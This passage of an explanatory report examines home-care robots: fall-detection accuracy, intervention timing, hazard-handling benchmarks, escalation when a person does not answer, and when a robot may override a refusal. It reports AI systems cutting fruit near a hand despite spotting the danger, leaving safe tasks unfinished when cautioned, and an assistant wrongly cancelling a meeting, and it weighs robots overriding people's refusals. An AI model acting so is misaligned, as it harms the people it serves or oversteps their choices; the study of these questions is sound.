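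The next table compares these results with two studies of real falls. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored residents of a Japanese care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a home system of wearable sensors and wireless beacons.

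| Detector | Falls caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling camera in a care home (Kamo and colleagues) | 39 of 74 real falls | About one every six days |
| Wearable sensors and beacons at home | 92% of real falls | 0.65 a day |
| Descent rule in a bedroom (Junca and Junca) | 7 of 9 staged falls | 23.9 a day |
| Trained classifier in the same bedroom | 6 of 9 staged falls | 14.2 a day |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same bedroom | 4 of 9 staged falls | None in 76 hours |

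The care-home study is the strongest of these, because two researchers checked the recordings for falls without knowing what the camera system or the staff had reported. The camera system estimates the position of 18 points on the body and raises an alert when their movement looks like a fall. It detected just over half of the falls, while staff reports included only 28%. After a software update, it detected 68%, but Kamo and colleagues don't attribute the improvement to the update, since they tested the new version on different residents.

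About 45% of the camera's alerts were real, five times the share in the illustration, mainly because these residents fell so often. Six people had 74 falls in 267 days of observation, or about 277 falls per 1,000 days. If the same camera monitored someone who fell 10 times in 1,000 days, and still raised a false alert every six days, only about 3% of its alerts would be real. That estimate may be too low, because people who are unsteady on their feet probably also cause more false alerts.

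The multiple sclerosis result looks better, but it is based on only 270 seconds of fall data. The researchers also tested their method on parts of the same dataset they used to develop it, not on a new group of people.

Gemini raised no false alarms in 76 hours, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.2 a day, so the test was far too short to establish a rate of one every ten days. The falls were also staged. Most of the visible falls it missed ended at the edge of the picture, and the instruction said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. When Junca and Junca deleted that sentence, the model caught all nine visible falls and still raised no false alarms in a sample of 73 ordinary clips. But it also reported a fall both times that someone lay down on the floor on purpose. Deleting the sentence had an effect like lowering the numerical threshold in an ordinary detector,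 which catches more falls but can also raise more false alarms.

Detecting more falls doesn't necessarily leave people better off. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review of hospitals and long-term care, did not find conclusive evidence that detection systems reduce falls or injuries. This is unsurprising, because the alarm sounds only after someone has fallen. Its benefit should come from bringing help sooner.

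### Intervening at the right moment

A household robot can't rely on a separate detector for every danger. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that watch continuously and decide for themselves when to respond. In their own system, ProAgent, a small model repeatedly decides whether to stay silent or respond, and a larger one determines whom to address and what to say or do. The researchers trained the small model on 224,268 decision sequences derived from 20,258 videos.

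They tested ProAgent and four general-purpose models in 60 cases with a robot called Reachy Mini. In twenty cases the robot needed to give guidance during an activity, and in another twenty it needed to warn of an emerging mistake or risk. In the other twenty, which they label interaction, it needed to recognise that a person needed something and stay engaged. The researchers gave each system a general role and a list of things the robot could do, but didn't tell it what would happen or when to respond.

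The timing error is the average number of seconds between the system's response and the right moment, whether early or late. The outcome score is the share of required events that took place with the right content and the right person or object. It drops to zero if the robot gets the required sequence of events wrong.

| System | Guidance: error, outcome | Warning: error, outcome | Interaction: error, outcome |
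|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 s, 0.759 | 4.08 s, 0.712 | 11.06 s, 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s, 0.821 | 1.62 s, 0.827 | 9.15 s, 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s, 0.480 | 21.39 s, 0.326 | 10.09 s, 0.189 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 s, 0.748 | 2.35 s, 0.719 | 9.03 s, 0.618 |
| ProAgent | 1.28 s, 0.910 | 1.26 s, 0.893 | 1.98 s, 0.849 |

ProAgent did best throughout, but its developers ran the comparison, and with twenty cases in a category, a few very late responses could greatly change an average. Slow replies may also account for part of the gap, since a model could recognise a danger promptly and still speak too late. In the same researchers' video tests, three commercial models took 15 to 20 seconds to produce their first words, including network delays, while ProAgent took about one second.

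GPT-6 Astra's average error of four seconds in timing warnings matters very little for someone who has already fallen. Junca and Junca cite a study of people over 90 in which roughly four in five of the people who had a fall were at least once unable to stand up again without help, and three in ten of that group spent an hour or longer on the floor. Even the average timing error of 38 seconds in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring* (2026), a study of patient monitoring, is short compared with an hour. Missed falls were a bigger problem in that study, since the system failed to detect about a quarter of them in a small checked sample. But if the robot is meant to prevent a fall by warning someone about a wet floor, a warning four seconds late is no use, because the person could be on the floor within about a second of slipping.

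A child near a road leaves even less room for error. Suppose a boy four metres from the kerb runs towards it at 2.5 metres per second, reaching the road in 1.6 seconds. If a robot responds 4 seconds late, he has already been in the road for more than two seconds. If it responds 1.26 seconds late, which is ProAgent's average error for warnings, a third of a second remains, too little for a parent to hear the warning and catch him. To be useful, the robot would have to respond to something earlier, such as a ball rolling towards the kerb. Many balls roll towards kerbs without a child following, so earlier warnings would mean more false alarms.

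An average timing error doesn't show whether a robot responded too early or too late. In a separate test on 250 video questions, researchers told ProAgent's timing model what to watch for. It responded within two seconds of the right moment 143 times, too early 71 times and too late 10 times, and it failed to respond 26 times. If the model also tends to respond too early in homes, its errors would endanger people less than the averages suggest but interrupt them more.

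Needless responses are still frequent by the standards of a safety alarm. The researchers also gave the systems a general role, such as a cooking assistant who should attend to progress and safety, and showed them 200 videos. ProAgent responded outside the expected moments 0.18 times a minute, or about 11 times an hour. Some of those responses may have been useful, and the researchers chose videos in which there was something to comment on, so this figure can't be used to predict the total for a full day at home. But an alarm that called the woman's daughter at anywhere near that rate would be intolerable.

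### Recognising a hazard and dealing with it

A robot can recognise a danger in time and then do the wrong thing. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 23 simulated robot-arm tasks. Ten contained a hazard that the robot could deal with, such as a power strip beside a plant that needed watering. Eight had no hazard. In the other five, the goal itself was dangerous, such as cutting a battery, so the robot should refuse. Five models attempted each task 100 times. All five are older than the models in the ProAgent study, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do, but the ways they failed are still useful to know.

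The researchers scored finishing a task separately from finishing it safely. These are the averages for the ten hazardous tasks that a robot could do safely:

| Model | Finished | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 40% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50% | 21% |
| InternVL 2.5 4B | 38% | 12% |

The scores differ because a robot can water a plant without first moving the power strip out of the way. In one version of this task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both watered the plant every time, but GPT-4o did so safely in 73% of attempts and GPT-4o mini in none. When the researchers gave GPT-4o mini an easier grip, it finished the task in 100% of attempts, up from 64%, but its safe completions fell from 36% to zero.

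A robot can also stay safe by leaving its tasks unfinished. When the researchers added explicit safety advice to the instructions for four of the tasks, GPT-4o ended more attempts in a safe state. But it also left many more tasks unfinished, so its rate of safe completion fell from 59% to 21%.

GPT-4o initially missed the hazard in about 18% of attempts at hazardous tasks and reported a hazard in about 46% of attempts at harmless ones. GPT-4o mini missed more hazards (about 33%) but raised fewer false alarms (about 15%). These percentages are recalculated from averages over all 23 tasks. A test with mostly hazardous tasks makes a cautious model look better than it would in a kitchen where hardly any tasks are hazardous.

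In some versions of the test, the robot could ask for help, and a simulated person would then deal with the hazard. Without this option, no model ended in a safe state in the two hazardous tasks that involved a person, although GPT-4o finished 94% of its attempts. With the option, GPT-4o finished just as often and did so safely 88% of the time. On the electrical tasks, the rate of safe completion was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when help was available.

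Human help doesn't explain all of the improvement. Qwen2-VL 7B never used the option to ask for human help on the electrical tasks, yet its safe completions rose from 16% to 37% when that option was on its list. Apparently the longer list of actions changed the model's choices, but the study doesn't establish why.

Models that recognised a hazard did not always ask for help. In one task the robot had to cut fruit close to a person's hand. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2-VL 72B identified the danger in all 100 attempts but never asked for help, and cut the fruit anyway. GPT-4o asked in 88 attempts and finished safely in 80 of them, but it made 168 requests, often repeating one when the robot's movement had failed for some other reason. Tests of a household robot like this would need to cover what it does after it identifies a hand near the knife, because identifying the danger does not by itself protect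 the person.

### Physical events and social events

A robot can detect a hot pan, a body on the floor or a power strip next to a plant. Telling a play fight from a real one also takes social understanding, because a boy may push another to the ground in the same way whether he is playing or angry.

Even fall detection needs a little of this understanding, because lying down differs from falling partly in whether the person meant to do it. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 135 laboratory falls, not counting falls from bed. In 87 of them, it registered that the person had gone down but described the movement as deliberate, such as crouching or sitting down.

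The interaction cases in Yang, Liang and colleagues' study come closest to testing social understanding. All five systems had their lowest outcome scores in that category, which suggests that people's needs are harder to recognise and respond to than an emerging mistake or risk. This evidence is weak because those cases also required the robot to stay engaged, which could also explain the low scores. Separate recordings show a person holding their lower leg and a visitor looking around in a library. Either might want help or might be content. The researchers suggest that a robot should check before assuming, which works because there is one person to ask and asking does little harm.

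Asking works less well with two boys on the ground, because both may say they are only playing even when one is frightened. Neither the ProAgent study nor *ResponsibleRobotBench* tests whether a system can tell a play fight from a real one, so neither can resolve the Karlsruhe visitors' doubt about robots in a school playground. The human-related hazards in *ResponsibleRobotBench* are knives near people, which require judging distance, not motive. A suitable test would pair clips of similar movements with different meanings, include what happened beforehand, and give credit for watching a little longer or fetching an adult.

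A robot that scored well on such a test could still raise mostly false alarms if the base rate of real emergencies is low. Suppose that a playground has fifty play fights for every real one, and that a robot classifies 90% of each correctly. For each real fight, it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 5 false ones on average, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. If it fetched a teacher each time, it would waste some of the teacher's time, but if it separated the children itself, it would break up a game about six times out of seven.

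## How should a robot ask, and what should it do if nobody answers?

Most of a fall detector's alarms can be false, so a robot usually has good reason to ask "Are you all right?" before it calls an ambulance. But the people who most need the ambulance are the least able to reply, so the robot also needs a plan for when nobody answers, including how long to wait and whom to contact next.

### From the thud to the phone call

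Suppose the 82-year-old woman is in the bathroom with the door closed, and her robot detects a heavy thud from the hall. The robot could respond in seven steps.

| Step | What the robot does | What silence could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Registers the thud | Nothing yet, because the robot hasn't asked her anything |
| Speak | "I heard a thud. Are you all right?" | She is unconscious, or she dropped the shampoo and can't hear over the shower |
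| Wait | Listens for ten seconds | She is winded, or wants to get up before she answers |
| Repeat | Asks again, louder, and flashes the bathroom light | She can't speak, or she is fine and annoyed |
| Warn | "I'll ring your daughter in thirty seconds unless you say stop" | She wants the call, or she hasn't heard this either |
| Call | Rings the daughter, then the emergency services if she doesn't pick up | The daughter is driving, or her phone is in another room |
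| Report | Tells both women whom it has called and what they said | The woman may not know that help is coming |

The warning changes the robot from one that asks first to one that acts unless stopped. Treating her silence as permission makes sense only if she heard the warning.

Repeating the question helps most if the robot changes how it asks. If her hearing aids are on the bedside table, she probably won't hear the question the second time either, but she might notice a flashing light. The robot should also accept responses other than "yes" and "no". A groan or a knock on the door shows that she is conscious, but a robot listening only for those two words would record it as silence.

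The report matters even after the robot has reached someone. A woman who knows that her daughter is ten minutes away has less reason to try to stand on an injured leg. The daughter needs to know whether an ambulance is coming too.

### Watches and phones that already do this

Consumer devices already use a sequence like this one. Apple says that when an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and displays an alert that the wearer can dismiss by tapping "I'm OK". If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for a response and doesn't call by itself. If the wearer has been immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown, while tapping the wrist and sounding an alert that gets louder so that people nearby can hear it. When the countdown ends, it calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with the wearer's location. The message repeats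 more quietly so that the wearer or a bystander can talk. After the call, the watch sends a message to the wearer's emergency contacts.

The watch treats movement as a partial substitute for an answer. This avoids many emergency calls about people who have got up and walked on without looking at their wrist. But if a woman with a broken hip is moving her arms and is too confused to press anything, the watch won't automatically call for help.

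Apple's phones and watches can also detect car crashes. According to a separate Apple page, they display an alert for 10 seconds, and if the user neither calls nor cancels, they start a 30-second countdown with loud whoops and strong vibration. In an older version of that page, the countdown was only 10 seconds.

Apple released Crash Detection in September 2022, and that winter skiers set it off by falling over. The emergency dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to the Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. In one week of January it received 185 false calls from Apple devices, twice its usual weekly total from all sources, Entrepreneur reports. Nearby Pitkin County received 15 to 20 automated calls a day, and by early 2023 none had been a real emergency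 on the slopes, according to iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*.

Each false call takes up time. Summit County's two call-takers looked into every one, and if they couldn't reach the phone's owner, the ski patrol went to check. Trina Dummer, the centre's interim director, told KUNC that this was "absolutely diverting essential resources away from people who need it" (*Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls*, 2023).

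The phones had asked first, but Android Authority explains that skiers didn't notice the buzzing and noise through several layers of clothing. They didn't answer only because they hadn't noticed the question. Dummer said that owners often didn't answer when her staff rang back, perhaps for the same reason.

These numbers come from a few places with many skiers in one winter, so we can't use them to estimate how often a robot would make needless calls from a flat. They also leave out the calls that helped. Apple told reporters that it had updated the software in late 2022 to reduce false calls, and that the feature had already helped save several lives (MacRumors, *Apple responds to false crash detection report*, 2023).

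### What happens when a deadline expires

Software researchers had faced the problem of unanswered questions two decades earlier. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. The assistants had adjustable autonomy, which means that they changed how much they decided by themselves as circumstances changed. Each assistant had to decide, for example, whether to tell colleagues that its user would be late.

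In the first version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. This helped, but one assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

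Scerri and colleagues write this plan as H(5)A, which means the human has control for five minutes and then the agent takes over. According to their model, the plan works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the person's and badly when they are much worse. The cancelled meeting is an example of the second case. When the deadline passed, the assistant knew no more about what its user wanted than it had when the wait began.

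Their alternative is for the assistant to postpone the meeting by, say, fifteen minutes, which annoyed people a little, and ask its user again. In their model, this helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, because the delay is wasted if the user is unlikely to answer at all and unnecessary if an answer is about to arrive. Repeated delays can also cause problems: an assistant with the earlier software postponed one meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time.

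A household robot can sometimes do the same. If a pan of oil is overheating and the woman hasn't answered, the robot can cut the power to the hob and then ask whether she wants it back on. She still makes the decision, and the oil cools in the meantime. If a woman is lying injured on the bathroom floor, the robot has no similar way to make her safe while it waits for an answer. It could ask a neighbour to stand by with a key, which would save time later, but her injury could still get worse.

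Ten people used the assistants between June and December 2000, and the software monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the researchers replaced the fixed limit with a method that compared whole sequences of asking, delaying and deciding, the assistants never repeated their earlier serious mistakes. Few systems of this kind have been used for so long, but the users all belonged to one research group, which included the system's developers, and mishandling a meeting does not injure anyone.

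Over the months of use, some people also began arriving a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. A countdown at home could similarly change behaviour, and an unsteady woman might fall while rushing to cancel it.

### How long to wait

There is a simple rule for choosing the deadline. Suppose the robot has asked its question and heard nothing so far. Let *h* be the chance that an answer arrives in the next second, *G* the amount by which the outcome improves if the person decides instead of the robot, and *w* the harm that one more second of delay adds. Waiting another second gains *hG* on average and loses *w*, so the robot should keep waiting while

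*hG* > *w*

This follows from Scerri and colleagues' formula for asking someone, waiting until a deadline *T* and then acting. Let *f*(*T*) be the rate at which answers arrive at time *T*, *S*(*T*) the chance that none has arrived by then, and *W*(*T*) the cost of having waited that long. If *G* stays constant, moving the deadline slightly later changes the expected value at the rate

*f*(*T*)*G* − *S*(*T*)*W*′(*T*)

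The best deadline is where this falls to zero. Dividing by *S*(*T*) turns the first term into *hG*, where *h* = *f*(*T*)/*S*(*T*) is the chance of an answer now, given that none has come so far. The second term becomes *w* = *W*′(*T*), the loss from a little more delay.

For a fall, an answer is useful mainly when the woman is fine, because it then saves a needless call. Let *p* be the chance that she is hurt, *q* the chance per second that she answers if she is fine, *C* the cost of a needless call, and *k* the harm that each second adds if she is hurt. The rule becomes

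(1 − *p*)*qC* > *pk*

In this invented example, *p* starts at 9%, as in the earlier illustration of false alarms. A woman who is fine has a 10% chance of answering in any second, and a woman who is hurt can't answer. A needless ambulance carries a penalty of 50, the same as a needless action in the model of acting and asking, and *k* is 0.3 per second, or roughly 1,000 over an hour on the floor.

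At first the left side is 4.55 and the right side is 0.027, so the robot should wait. If she were fine, she would probably answer soon, so each second of silence makes it more likely that she is hurt. *p* reaches 50% after 22 seconds and about 95% after 49 seconds, when the two sides are equal and the robot should call.

The deadline moves with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | When to call | Chance that she is hurt by then |
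|---|---|---|
| None | 49 seconds | 95% |
| Harm grows much faster (*k* = 10) | 15 seconds | 33% |
| The robot rings her daughter, at a cost of 5 | 27 seconds | 63% |
| Three in ten women who are fine never notice the question | 45 seconds | 24% |

If harm would come faster, the robot should call while it still thinks she is probably fine. The third row is a reason to ring the daughter before the ambulance, provided the daughter could help just as quickly. If the daughter lives an hour away, the robot would need to call someone closer.

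The last row resembles the ski slopes. Nearly everyone who will answer has done so by 45 seconds, so waiting another minute would hardly change the 24%. A longer countdown therefore does little for people who can't hear it. They need a different signal, such as a light or a call on another phone.

Scerri and colleagues note that if the chance of a reply and the harm from waiting stay the same from minute to minute, an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting rather than decide for itself. In the fall example, however, the robot eventually has to decide for itself, because the person's silence is evidence that something is wrong.

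Looking only one second ahead can also make a robot give up too early. If the woman is in the shower, she is unlikely to answer in the next second but quite likely to answer when the water stops. A robot that can hear the water should weigh up waiting until it stops.

All of this depends on *q*, which varies greatly with where the person is. Scerri and colleagues found that users took about five minutes to answer a question on their office computer and about an hour to answer a similar one on a handheld device. A robot would have to learn the response times for its own household, including how they change at night. Until it has, a cautious designer would choose a fixed countdown and let the household adjust it.

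### What airline pilots preferred

*Automation management strategies* (Olson and Sarter, 2000) surveyed 206 airline pilots, who work with two kinds of automation. Under what aviation researchers call management by consent, the automation asks first and can't act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under management by exception, it can start actions on its own, and the pilot steps in if something is wrong. This is close to acting unless stopped, although the automation doesn't necessarily pause for objections.

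The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they gave most often was control. But their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure was high, the workload was heavy or the tasks were less critical.

This is some of the better evidence that time itself changes what people want, because pilots were asked about time pressure and the importance of the task separately. It also agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that people want to be more involved when more is at stake. It doesn't settle what pilots want when a task is critical and time is short, because they favour consent more when a task is critical but less when time is short. A robot responding to a fall faces both conditions.

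The pilots reported preferences, which may differ from what they do in the air. They were also trained professionals who sit at the controls and expect the automation to require their input. The woman in the bathroom has no such training and wasn't expecting a question.

The survey also gives reason for caution about relying on people to object. Of the pilots, 78% had been surprised by automation at some point, and a substantial number thought overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites a study in which more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported with overriding came from having to reprogram the system rather than from taking over by hand.

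A robot that acts unless stopped can make objecting too difficult or too easy, or both. It is too difficult if the woman must find a menu on a touchscreen, and too easy if someone shouting "Stop!" on television can cancel her ambulance. The robot could let her stop it with a single spoken word from anywhere in the room, after checking that the voice is hers. If her voice is strained or muffled and fails the check, the robot could ask again.

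### Who should answer?

The woman usually knows best whether she is hurt, but she may not be able to say so. Her daughter knows her habits and might recognise that a thud at nine o'clock is the laundry basket. A carer in the building can open the door and look. A remote operator at an alarm company is a stranger but has the job of answering, whereas the daughter may be asleep.

Paluch, Aal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Heteromated Decision-Making* that a care robot seldom decides alone, because its decisions are part of what a group of people does together. They ran two workshops with ten experts from Austria, Germany and Japan, in fields including nursing, law, sociology and philosophy. The experts invented futures for care robots in one workshop and made small illustrated magazines about them in the other.

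One expert in human-computer interaction described carers and robots leading exercise sessions together. The expert thought a robot that decided much for itself might be a problem there, because the carer is supposed to be in control. Carers want to know what will happen next, so a predictable robot suits them better. Another expert objected to the workshop itself, arguing that the community that will use a robot should negotiate what it is for, rather than a group of scientists.

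That objection also limits the evidence. Ten academics discussing imagined robots can suggest how a care group might share decisions, but they can't report how residents and carers would want to. They also discussed care in general rather than emergencies, when nobody has time to negotiate. The idea does support negotiating before an emergency, when the woman, her daughter and her carer can calmly agree who gets the first call, who has a key, and when the robot should stop trying relatives and ring for an ambulance.

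Passing a question on doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for it. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the person has read it. If a robot texts the daughter, she may not answer either, so the robot should keep her deadline running until she replies that she is dealing with it.

The robot must also choose between trying people in turn and trying them together. Suppose the daughter has a 60% chance of answering within a minute and a neighbour has a 50% chance, and that one person's answer doesn't depend on the other's. If the robot rings both at once, the chance that at least one answers in the first minute is

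1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

If the robot rings the daughter first and the neighbour a minute later, it needs two minutes to reach the same 80%. Ringing both at once disturbs more people, and each may assume that the other is on the way. So the robot should ring both at once when a minute's delay matters, and tell the second person what the first has promised to do.

A remote operator can answer when nobody else does, but Yang and colleagues' participants were uneasy about what a stranger might see. As a compromise, the robot could open its camera to the operator only after the woman has twice failed to answer, and only if she agreed to this in advance.

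### Agreement under pressure

A quick "yes" can mislead a robot, just as silence can. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led 42 volunteers, mostly college students, to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

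The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot, lit up in red, directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs. According to Paul Robinette, who ran the study, all the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before.

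People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure, which people are more likely to trust when time is short. In earlier studies that used computer simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Time pressure could plausibly explain the difference, but the settings also differed in other ways. The volunteers had met the robot in person in a university building, where they may have assumed that somebody had checked it.

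Following the robot was also not obviously foolish. Smoke filled the route the volunteers knew, and a brightly lit emergency robot was pointing to another one. We cannot tell from 42 volunteers, most of them students, how an older person would respond to a robot she has lived with for a year. She might have learned to ignore it. But the result is evidence against assuming that people who have seen a robot make mistakes will catch its mistakes in an emergency.

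Pilots also check less under pressure, and experts can approve a bad plan when checking it takes more effort than they can spare. Olson summarises research in which people who are short of time use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources that seem most important, and stick to one strategy. In a 1999 simulator study, time pressure significantly reduced pilots' ability to notice when the automation had carried out an air traffic instruction wrongly. Olson also describes a test of a complicated flight-planning aid in which pilots often accepted routes that were risky because the aid had not accounted for where a storm was heading.

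The effect on a robot's question is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman needs an ambulance. The robot asks, "Shall I call an ambulance?" and she is startled. If startled people say yes 95% of the time when they need one and 70% of the time when they don't, her "yes" raises the chance only to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 37%

The robot has her agreement, but it has learned very little about whether she needs help. (The percentages are invented. The point is that a "yes" is weak evidence whenever people would have said it anyway.)

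It is better for the robot to ask about something that she knows and it doesn't, such as "Can you stand up?" or "Did you hit your head?" She can't answer these questions just by agreeing to the robot's plan. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she needs an ambulance. If 90% of people who need one say that they can't stand, but only 10% of those who don't need one say so, then that answer raises the chance to 79%. The robot should also describe what it has observed before it makes a suggestion, since "I heard a thud but I can't see you" gives her a chance to correct it.

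Some decisions are hard for a frightened person to make well when asked, so it is better for the household to make them beforehand. The office assistants in California let their users set rules in advance. Some users forbade their assistant to move meetings to lunchtime, and users could also forbid it to decide anything alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The woman could likewise tell her robot to ring her daughter after one unanswered question at night but two during the day, when she herself is more likely to be in the garden.

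## May a robot override a person who refuses help?

A household can agree beforehand whom its robot should call after a fall, but the person who falls may still tell it not to call anyone. If the robot calls anyway for that person's own good, rather than to protect someone else, its override is paternalistic. In the model of the overheating pan, turning the hob off scored higher than leaving it on even after the user had said no, unless the designer added a penalty for overriding the user. The size of that penalty should depend on what the user would lose by being overridden.

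### Four responses to a refusal

Suppose she has got to her feet with a swollen wrist. She tells the robot she doesn't need a doctor and asks it to fetch her car keys so she can drive to the chemist. The robot could warn her again that the wrist may be broken, tell her daughter, refuse to fetch the keys, or lock the front door.

Repeating a warning disturbs her but leaves the decision with her. If the robot adds something new, the repetition may even help her decide. By the tenth time, though, she may give in just to stop the noise. The robot in the frozen-lake story went to the other extreme and never mentioned the ice again.

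Telling her daughter takes away her control over who knows about the fall. She can still refuse a doctor, but she may have to defend that choice to someone with strong views about it, and the robot can't take the news back. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, add that people need some time unobserved to discover their limits and plan around them. They wrote their ethical framework for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a home companion for frail but mentally competent older people, and they conclude that such a robot should not normally report on its user to outsiders without permission.

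If the robot refuses to fetch the keys, it withholds only its own help. That matters little if the woman can walk to the hook by the door, but if she can't, the refusal may stop her as effectively as a lock. Withholding help also becomes coercion if the robot uses it to pressure her, for instance by refusing to make her tea until she agrees to see a doctor.

When a robot locks the door to stop a person leaving, it takes away her choice. Forcing her to accept help, such as by holding her arm still to bandage it, also takes away control of her body. Turning the hob off after she has said no is a mild form of prevention because she can turn it on again, but if the robot keeps turning it off, she can't cook.

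### Robot nurses and forced medication

The best-known experiments on robots that override patients concern physical force. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues first interviewed 30 residents aged 69 to 97 from nine homes for older people in southern Finland. The interviewer read each resident a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient.

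Most interviewees reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some found her more disturbing because she would know what she was doing. Many others said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons, and that she could check the order with the doctor.

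Four experiments followed, with 2,150 participants by the paper's count, although the samples analysed add up to 1,883. Participants read a story set in 2035 about a patient in compulsory treatment who refuses medicine. The chief physician has ordered the nurse to ensure the patient takes it. The nurse, who is either a woman called Lena or an advanced robot, has reason to believe the medicine isn't essential. In one version the nurse forces the patient to take it, and in the other the nurse disobeys the order and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right, necessary or inhumane. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for better conduct.

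| Participants | What else the researchers varied | How much lower the robot scored than the human for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if good, 0.68 if bad |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| 500 people online | Whether the supervising doctor was human or an AI | Lower with either doctor |

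In every experiment, the robot scored lower than the human for using force. Their scores did not differ consistently when they respected the refusal. Participants also generally preferred a nurse who respected the refusal to one who used force. The main exception was a human nurse who kept making mistakes. She scored 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for following her own judgement, perhaps because participants trusted the doctor's judgement more than hers. Participants did not make this exception for a robot that kept making mistakes.

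In the additional variations, a competent robot also scored lower than a competent human, so perceived incompetence alone doesn't explain why participants objected to the robot's use of force. When the patient died of a sudden illness that the story didn't connect to the nurse's decision, participants judged both nurses more harshly, but the gap between them remained. It also remained when an AI replaced the human doctor.

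The interviews suggest that people object to force from someone they can't reason with. If so, they might object less to a robot that could explain the order or put the patient through to the doctor, though Laakasuo and colleagues didn't test this.

These results are good evidence that people dislike a robot forcing medicine on someone who can do without it. They show much less about emergencies, because the medicine in the story isn't indispensable. One 83-year-old resident objected for that reason: "I don't think it should've forced the medication. Because it wasn't necessary." The story also leaves out whether the patient understood the refusal. The nurse could respect the refusal only by disobeying the doctor, so high scores for the nurse who did so could reflect approval of disobedience as well as respect for the patient.

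People may judge robots more harshly than humans only when the nurse uses force. In a later experiment with 524 people, mostly in Brazil and Portugal, a human or robot nurse gave a patient a health reason to take her medicine, then either accepted her refusal or told her she would have to take it. Participants again preferred the nurse who accepted the refusal, but judged the robot's conduct about as acceptable as the human's.

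### Grave harm and impaired capacity

The case for overriding someone is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. Respect for autonomy can itself be a reason to step in, because death would end all the person's later choices, while a mistaken intervention may delay them by only ten minutes.

Sorell and Draper discuss an example from the robot ethicists Sharkey and Sharkey, in which someone asks a lifting robot to drop her off a high balcony. They think the robot should refuse, because it normally couldn't tell whether she was competent to make the request. They would also expect a robot to stop an activity if its user fell or her vital signs suddenly changed, as a human helper who respected her choices would. But refusing to drop someone is withholding help, so it doesn't follow that the robot may hold her back if she climbs the railing herself, though few people would want it to stand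 by if she seemed about to jump.

The other argument for overriding a refusal concerns decision-making capacity, the ability to understand the information relevant to a choice, weigh it and reach a decision. Capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. A man who can no longer manage his savings may still be able to decide whether he wants a bath, and a fever can leave him confused for one night. If he can't understand what he is refusing, his refusal carries less weight than a considered one, though it may still express fear or discomfort that a carer should take seriously.

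In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012), Sharkey and Sharkey give an example of how the decision to restrain someone can depend on her condition. If an elderly person opens a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives, it would be wrong for a carer to leap on her and restrain her, but restraint may be appropriate if she has severe suicidal tendencies. A robot's camera would record the same movement in both cases, so the robot could distinguish them only if someone had told it about those tendencies. Even with that information, the robot could be wrong to restrain her, because she might only want a knife to prepare food.

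### Whose place it is to interfere

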